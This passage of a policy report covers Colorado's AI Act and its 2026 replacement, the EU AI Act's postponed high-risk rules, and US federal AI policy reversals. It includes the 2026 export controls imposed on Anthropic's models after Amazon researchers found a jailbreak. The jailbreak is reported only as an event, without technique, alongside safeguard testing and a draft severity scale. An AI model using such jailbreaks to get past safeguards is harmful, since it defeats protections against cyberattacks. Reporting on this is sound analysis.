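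### A duty to look for discrimination in advance

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered software that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or public services. According to the official summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the act required developers, which build such systems, and deployers, which use them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavour people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. An employer could therefore have been liable for software that wrongly screened out older applicants, even if nobody at the company intended it.

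"Reasonable care" alone gives a company little idea of what to do on a Monday morning, so the act listed specific tasks. If a deployer completed them, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. The deployer had to:

- run a risk-management programme for the system
- complete an impact assessment, and check every year that the system was not discriminating
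- tell people when the system was a substantial factor in a decision about them
- let them correct wrong data, and appeal to a human where technically feasible
- publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks
- tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that a system had discriminated

An impact assessment is a written examination of a system's purpose, data, performance and risks. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants can't complete one alone, because it doesn't know how the vendor trained or tested the software. The act therefore required developers to supply the documentation needed for the assessment. This made each company's compliance depend partly on another's, and developers and the businesses using their software later fought over who should pay if it discriminated.

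The legislature passed the bill within four weeks. Senators introduced it on 10 April 2024, the House received it on 3 May, and both chambers had approved the final text by 8 May, the last day of the session. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill, complaining that nobody had analysed where existing law fell short before legislators introduced it.

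Polis signed the bill on 17 May but wrote to legislators about his doubts. He praised the sponsors' interest in "preventing discrimination and prioritizing consumer protection" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He also warned of a "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026 (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*).

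Polis also objected that discrimination law had traditionally targeted intentional conduct, whereas the act applied a negligence standard, according to the law firm Littler's *Colorado’s Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden*. That overstated the difference, because American employment law has recognised since 1971 that a hiring practice can discriminate through its results, whatever the employer intended. The larger change was that Colorado wanted companies to look for such results before anyone complained.

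### Two years of failed repairs

Polis had given legislators more than 20 months to improve the act. A task force created by the legislature reported in February 2025 that its members could agree on some small changes but remained firmly divided over other issues, including the duty of care. In late April, Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader and the act's main sponsor, introduced SB 25-318 to narrow the act. He abandoned the bill a week later for lack of agreement, and a separate attempt to postpone the act failed before the session ended.

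Legislators returned in August 2025 for a special session that Polis had called mainly to deal with a budget shortfall. They considered several replacements for the act, but a tentative deal on how developers and deployers should share liability collapsed, and they reduced Rodriguez's bill, SB 25B-004, to a delay. The bill, which Polis signed on 28 August, moved the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and left every duty in place. According to the Colorado Sun (2026), the delay was meant to allow more negotiation amid objections from industry and interest groups.

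The postponement gave the parties time to bargain. In October 2025, Polis convened a working group of businesses, consumer advocates and others. In March 2026, the group published a proposal that dropped the duty of care and built the law around notices and rights for people affected by automated decisions.

The final law kept many details of the work group's proposal. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes proposals to let lenders combine the new notice with those that federal credit law already requires, to make companies keep records for three years, and to have the attorney general adapt notices to different kinds of decision. The final law includes all three. Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* states that the replacement bill would enact many of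 the group's recommendations.

### The federal campaign against the act

The federal government had meanwhile turned against state AI laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that aimed to replace varied state rules with a light national framework. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. The order singled out Colorado's act on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order cannot by itself preempt state law, so the administration needed a court or Congress to overturn the act.

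A lawsuit gave it an opening. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block enforcement. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* counts six constitutional claims. They included the following arguments:

- **Free speech.** xAI treated the development of an AI model as expression. It argued that the act would make its chatbot Grok promote the state's views, including on racial justice.
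- **Vagueness.** It said that the act left key terms undefined and so invited arbitrary enforcement.
- **Interstate commerce.** It objected to the burden on companies and business outside Colorado.
- **Equal protection.** It argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment.

On 24 April, the Justice Department asked to join the case on the last of these grounds. It argued that companies would have to discriminate to prevent unintended differences between groups, and it objected to an exemption for efforts to increase diversity. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links the request to the December order. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls it the federal government's first attempt under that order to invalidate a state AI law.

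No court has decided whether these arguments are right. xAI had reason to be cautious about its chances, because a federal court had already refused xAI's request to block a California law on AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI's appeal in the California case was pending when it sued Colorado.

Three days after the Justice Department's motion, the court paused the case at the parties' request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) barred Weiser from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement passed that session, and from investigating violations of either. The magistrate judge found that a pause would save the parties costs and serve the public interest, but did not assess the constitutional claims. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the act was due to take effect on 30 June,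 so the order prevented enforcement on that date unless the court ruled first.

Squire Patton Boggs attributes the push for a replacement partly to federal pressure. That pressure can explain only so much, because Polis had asked for major changes 19 months before Trump's order, and the working group had published its proposal before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have discouraged the 2024 act's defenders from holding out for more, but it was not the source of the new design.

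### What the replacement removed

Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The table compares it with the 2024 act. The new duties are from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), and Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* also lists the main omissions.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
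| Risk programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Developers' documentation | Information needed for an impact assessment | Intended uses, known limits, categories of training data and important updates |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons for the decision | Plain account of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
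| Correction of personal data | Required | Required, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable, by a trained person with power to change the result |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Public summary of systems in use | Required | Dropped |
| Correcting a violation | A defence for firms that follow a recognised risk framework and correct violations | Usually 60 days to correct it before enforcement, until 2030 |

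The new act also leaves out the general duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. A separate law, HB 26-1263, now requires operators of conversational AI services to make that disclosure, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

The new act mostly leaves people a right to learn about software's role in decisions and to object. Suppose a landlord uses software to score applicants and rejects one whose file contains someone else's eviction. The applicant can find out that software influenced the decision, correct the record and ask for a person to reconsider. But the landlord does not have to check whether the software scores disabled applicants lower than others. Notices to individual applicants may not reveal such a pattern if no single applicant can see it.

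Existing discrimination law still applies, and SB 26-189 settles the liability dispute that contributed to the failure of the 2025 talks. A court that finds unlawful discrimination must divide fault between the developer and the deployer in proportion to their responsibility. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discriminatory conduct. Legislators could have added rules like these to the 2024 act and kept the impact assessments, so the liability dispute does not explain why they dropped the assessments.

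The sponsors also gave ease of compliance as a reason. Senate President James Coleman said the bill reflected years of work on a framework that protects consumers and "is reasonable for businesses to comply with" (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Costs are a legitimate reason to change a law, but neither side had results from the old one, because Colorado repealed the impact assessments before any company had to complete one. The state never learned what the assessments would have cost or how much discrimination they would have uncovered.

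Colorado's new act still covers many systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written shortly before the act was due to apply, compares it with California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. California's rules cover only systems that substantially replace human judgment, while Colorado's act also covers tools that only guide or assist a decision, as long as their output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Colorado also has no general exemption for small companies or nonprofits, whereas California's rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds.

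The act excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for decisions of this kind and the provider's terms forbid that use. Grok may fall outside the act if xAI's terms forbid such use. This exclusion and the loss of the duty to prevent discrimination remove much of what xAI and the Justice Department had objected to.

### A new deadline with the rules still in draft

SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by that date. Davis Polk describes the start as conditional on those rules, but the statute contains no such condition.

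Weiser's office took informal comments until 13 July and published draft rules on 11 August. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the draft rules proposed standards for deciding when software "materially influences" a decision and what counts as "meaningful human review". They also extended duties to "midstream" developers, which come between a system's original developer and its deployer. The office had promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the revision was dated 6 October, less than three months before companies had to comply.

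At the public hearing on 26 October, business and consumer groups still disagreed about the draft rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or failing that, a grace period or staged start. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the office later. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

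Crenshaw also complained that the office had published no figures for the cost of complying. The Chamber had made a similar complaint about the 2024 bill. Colorado had therefore spent more than two years rewriting its law without a public estimate outsiders could use to weigh the costs against the benefits. The state lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but only within five days of their publication.

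The court's order may matter more than the January date. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on enforcement, within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. Weiser's office cannot act, then or later, on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order does not limit this protection to xAI. Suppose Weiser adopts the rules on 20 December 2026, xAI files on 17 January and the court decides on 1 April. Companies would have to obey the new law from 1 January, but the office could act only on violations after 15 April. Searches have found no injunction ruling, and the timetable would not have required xAI to file its request before the final rules appeared.

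Even then, enforcement may be modest. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, based on an estimate that it would need two-fifths of an additional employee. Each January from 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators how many cases the office has brought and how many chances to correct violations it has offered. These reports would help legislators judge the law, but the reporting requirement expires on 1 January 2030, along with the 60-day correction period in the same subsection.

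*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July 2026, the Trump administration published a proposal against state AI laws that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had already repealed the original act.

### Why the EU's high-risk rules needed standards

The EU's AI Act also covers hiring, credit, education and public services, and adds areas such as policing, border control and AI inside regulated products. Its duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on the companies that develop them. A developer must manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

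The Act does not say how accurate a hiring system must be or which tests prove that its data are suitable. As with European rules for toys and machinery, legislators wrote the goals and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The arrangement works in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover the law's requirements.
2. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, draft the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
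3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.
4. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption that its product meets the corresponding legal requirement.

Standards are voluntary, so the law could have applied without them. But developers would have had to work out what "appropriate" accuracy meant and defend their answer to a regulator that had no agreed measure either. The lack of standards also had a direct legal effect on some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, because their developers could check their own compliance only if they followed harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, they needed an outside body to certify the system.

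The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. Legislators did not agree on the final Act until 2024, so the committees began work on standards for a law whose text could still change. The committees missed the deadline. In October 2025, ten months before the first high-risk duties were due to apply, CEN and CENELEC opened the first draft standard, on quality management, for public comment. They hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

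Public authorities were late too. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines explaining which systems count as high-risk. A company that makes software for sorting job applications could have had to comply without a finished standard, official guidance or, in some countries, a regulator to ask.

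### From a movable start to fixed dates

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available. After that decision, companies would have had six months to prepare for the rules on uses such as hiring and twelve months for those on AI in regulated products. If the Commission never made the decision, the rules would have applied on two backstop dates.

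The Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules but rejected the trigger. They reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, made the backstop dates fixed start dates.

| Duty | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the trigger, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
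| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the trigger, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 2 August 2027 |

Fixed dates are easier to plan for. Under the trigger, a company could not have known in early 2026 whether it had one year left or nearly two, and the Commission would have controlled when the rules took effect. But the trigger could only have made the rules apply earlier than the dates in the final law, not later. If the Commission had found the standards ready on 1 March 2027, the rules for hiring software would have applied from 1 September, three months earlier than they now will. If the standards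 had still been unfinished at the end of 2027, those rules would have applied from 2 December anyway, the same date as in the final law.

The final law therefore guarantees a start date, but the standards may not exist by then. If the standards are delayed by another year, companies will face the problem that the postponement was meant to solve, and legislators will be asked again for more time.

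Regulation 2026/1744 also made the Act stricter in one area by prohibiting AI systems for creating child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed these bans, but legislators added them after Grok users produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. They also rejected a proposal to let companies skip registration when they decide that a system in a high-risk field is not itself high-risk. Other changes eased the burden on business, for example by letting somewhat larger companies use the simplified documentation already available to small ones.

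The new dates also allow more systems to qualify for an exemption. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their developers later change the design significantly. Moving the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 gives developers 16 more months to bring systems for private use to market under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

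### How much did unreadiness explain?

It is well documented that the standards were late. The Commission's deadline, the missed delivery and the first draft for comment all came before the proposal to postpone the rules, and even a regulator with no political sympathy for industry would have had reason to worry about the delay. The sandbox delay has a similar explanation, since companies cannot use a programme that their national authority has not built.

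In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. Four months later, the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules as part of a wider plan to reduce regulation, including privacy and data law. By then the standards had fallen further behind schedule, but pressure from companies, some member governments and Washington had also grown.

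The Commission could have written common specifications instead, without a new law of this kind. The Act allows this when requested standards are late or inadequate, and companies that follow the specifications receive the same presumption of compliance as the standards would give. Writing good specifications in a few months would have been difficult, perhaps no easier than finishing the standards. But because the Commission had this option, the missing standards did not make a 16-month delay unavoidable.

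Colorado also had trouble getting ready, though this is less well documented. By late April 2026, two months before the 2024 act was due to apply, the attorney general had adopted no final rules to implement it, and companies disputed the meaning of central terms. More time and official examples could have reduced both problems. Neither problem was evidence that impact assessments did not work. The working group brought out what companies and consumer advocates could accept, which is useful for judging a law's chances of survival but is little help in estimating how often hiring or lending software discriminates.

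The EU and Colorado can therefore learn very different things from their choices. If the EU keeps its new dates, companies will have to test high-risk systems and document the results, and regulators may learn which duties were worth the cost. Colorado will have complaints, requests for human review and perhaps a few enforcement cases to learn from. Its legislators could later restore assessments for a single use such as hiring, but they would have to argue for them without the records the 2024 act would have produced.

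## What happened when Washington imposed and lifted AI controls within months or weeks?

The US government reversed its AI policy several times between January 2025 and October 2026. The first two reversals followed a change of president and had little to do with new evidence. The later ones happened within a single administration, after AI models had become much better at finding flaws in software. By then officials had new evidence, but they published few of their reasons. The most drastic measure was an export control that took Anthropic's two most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days.

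### Two Biden rules that Trump ended

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest provision required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later used, to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Most other provisions gave tasks to federal agencies, such as writing guidance on testing.

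Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to the White House (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). His party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing agencies to find and undo anything they had done under the old order that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. Officials therefore reviewed the policy after Trump had ended it, so the first sign of learning, new information before the reversal, is missing. This is one of the report's clearest cases of political adjustment. But the government kept the AI Safety Institute, the testing body it had set up under Biden, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

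The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months. The Commerce Department issued it a week before Biden left office, to control where companies could build the most powerful AI systems. Companies could ship advanced chips almost freely to 18 close allies. Most other countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models.

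Commerce announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and had damaged relations with the countries facing caps. Commerce promised a replacement and meanwhile issued guidance against using Huawei's AI chips. The administration then turned to promoting exports, and in July 2025 Trump created a programme that bundles American chips, software and models for allies and gives selected companies faster licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

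Chipmakers and foreign governments had complained about the Diffusion Rule since January, so officials had some new information about its likely effects, and the rescission was in line with those complaints. But the caps had never applied, so nobody could check the complaints against results. Commerce recorded its reasons mainly in a press release. The rule would have put model weights on the government's list of controlled items. Because it was rescinded, that entry did not exist when Commerce wanted to restrict an AI model a year later, in June 2026, according to Harvard Law Review.

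### A review period cut from 90 days to 30

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials in an administration that had until then mostly opposed AI rules, including state rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. Officials then drafted an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

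Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May in front of executives from the leading AI companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some guests were already on planes. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, formerly his chief adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on a worry among some in the industry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) says Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among those who had also lobbied against the order.

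Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised version in private. The table compares the two versions, drawing on Lennett, Frazier and Rozenshtein, and on *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

| Term | Draft for 21 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
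| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out |
| Which models count as "covered frontier models" | A classified test of cyber capabilities, led by the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same, with the NSA's director deciding |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |

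Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but lost overall, since Trump signed nearly the same text.

*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes the signed order, which invites developers to ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and help it choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The 30-day period comes before the release to those partners. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* describes it as the 30 days before public release, which might come later. Binarybreakaway also believes that the revision removed a plan to "vet" models. That seems to be a mistake based on early press descriptions, because comparisons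 with the leaked draft found no such cut.

This episode looks like learning if the comparison is with January 2025. Mythos had since shown what a model could do to computer security, and the administration moved towards government testing, as that evidence suggested it should. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The new order restored only part of Biden's, which had made reporting compulsory, while the new one did not.

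Between 21 May and 2 June, though, nobody is known to have given Trump new facts about the models. There was a reasonable case for a shorter review. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models, and they doubt that CAISI could handle a queue. At that rate, 90-day reviews would leave about six models under examination at once, and 30-day reviews about two. But the White House did not publish this or any other reason for choosing 30 days, so a later official could not tell whether the number reflected an estimate of the work or a compromise with the industry.

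In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had also warned that without a settled process, a White House under pressure would respond to an AI threat with whatever it could "cook up in short order". Their warning was tested ten days after the signing.

### How a letter to one company shut down a service worldwide

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for cyber defence.

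Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On the morning of Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that a letter followed at about 5.30 p.m. and that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

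The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model in the United States or abroad. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT from Italy for a similar reason.

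Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. It had used the same method to stop Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025. The bureau can send these letters without consulting the public. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that they also do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

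Lawyers disputed whether export law reaches this far. Harvard Law Review sets out the main problems:

- The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it covered foreign nationals from everywhere and did not name any such use.
- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code.
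- In 2016 the same bureau had explained that potential access to a technology is not a release.

Commerce could have answered that a rival with access to a model can copy it through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the export rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government, calling its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

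### Security measure or retaliation?

Administration officials said Anthropic had left them no choice. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official told Politico that "export controls were a last resort", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

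A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything and said the government had not given it details, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government's account and the source's may conflict less than they seem to, since a company can refuse to withdraw a product and still be willing to repair it.

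People had reason to suspect retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the two sides were in a legal fight. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. After the shutdown, R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quoted Adam Thierer as saying that the administration's priority now appeared to be "taking down Anthropic".

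Other evidence counts against a simple vendetta. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A concern that China had gained access to Mythos, described in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, may also have contributed to the controls. If it did, this would help explain why the letter covered Mythos, although the Amazon report was about Fable, and why officials used export law.

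The evidence of a security threat was weak relative to the severity of the government's response. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including one of its own small models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Officials seem more likely to have acted hastily on a security concern about a company they already distrusted than to have used security as a pretext.

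It would help to settle the matter if we knew whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked about this in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), along with about ten other questions on evidence, legal authority and the criteria for lifting the controls. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He said CAISI does this work, but S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no comparison between models.

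### What Anthropic promised, and what Commerce kept open

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In the letter granting permission, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found that suitable safeguards were in place. He removed the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

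According to Lutnick's second letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

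Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when Commerce sent its first letter.

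The bargain resembles the one Italy's Garante struck with OpenAI in 2023, except that the Garante published its conditions. Anthropic's precise commitments to Commerce are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

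This case shows the first sign of learning. During the 18 days, the government received results from tests of other models and of a new safeguard, and Commerce updated its evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Lifting the controls was consistent with that information. But Anthropic had said publicly on the first evening that other models could find the same flaws, so comparing the models before sending the letter might have avoided the shutdown.

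The public record is thin because Commerce handled everything through letters to one company. The most useful written lesson comes from a scale for jailbreak severity that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. Commerce is not required to use the scale.

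The later request to OpenAI is slight evidence that officials had found a milder method. They limited who received GPT-5.6 at launch instead of recalling it from the public afterwards. But OpenAI agreed to the limits, so this doesn't show what Commerce would do if the next company refused.

The episode was short but did considerable harm. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt people who use such models to defend computer systems and angered Europeans. An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users around the world, and mentions a Japanese laboratory that advertised its new model as free of "the risk of export controls". Both are awkward for a government with a programme to sell American AI to its allies. No one seems to have measured the losses as economists did for Italy.

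The episode also probably changed how companies read the order of 2 June. Asked at the hearing what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The order still rules out mandatory licensing, but companies now have reason to think they might face export controls if they decline a voluntary review. Sacks had opposed the May draft partly because he feared this outcome, but he later supported the export control that made it more likely.

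### A reversal on British testing

In 2026, the administration asked American developers not to share new models before release with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

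The request probably dates from the summer or later. Anthropic said on 12 June that the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That would have been very unlikely if developers were already following such a request.

Outsiders cannot check whether this reversal reflects learning, because officials published no reason for the request or its withdrawal. They may have found that British tests were useful, given way to an ally, or corrected an earlier mistake. Withdrawing the request was still sensible if CAISI was short of testers, because a second government laboratory can find problems that the first one misses.

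### Who should review frontier models?

By late June, AI executives who had supported Trump's promise to leave their industry alone were complaining that his case-by-case interventions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). In July the administration was considering an independent body to check the safety of AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan was based on FINRA, a private organisation funded by American brokers that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would also report to the SEC. Bessent helped to draft the plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, according to a media report relayed by Yicai's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*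 (2026).

Such a body could hire engineers at industry salaries and change its rules faster than Congress can change a law. But it would depend on money from the companies it judges, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a few large members could have a great deal of influence over it. FINRA, by comparison, oversees thousands of brokerage firms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the body's success would depend on how it is designed.

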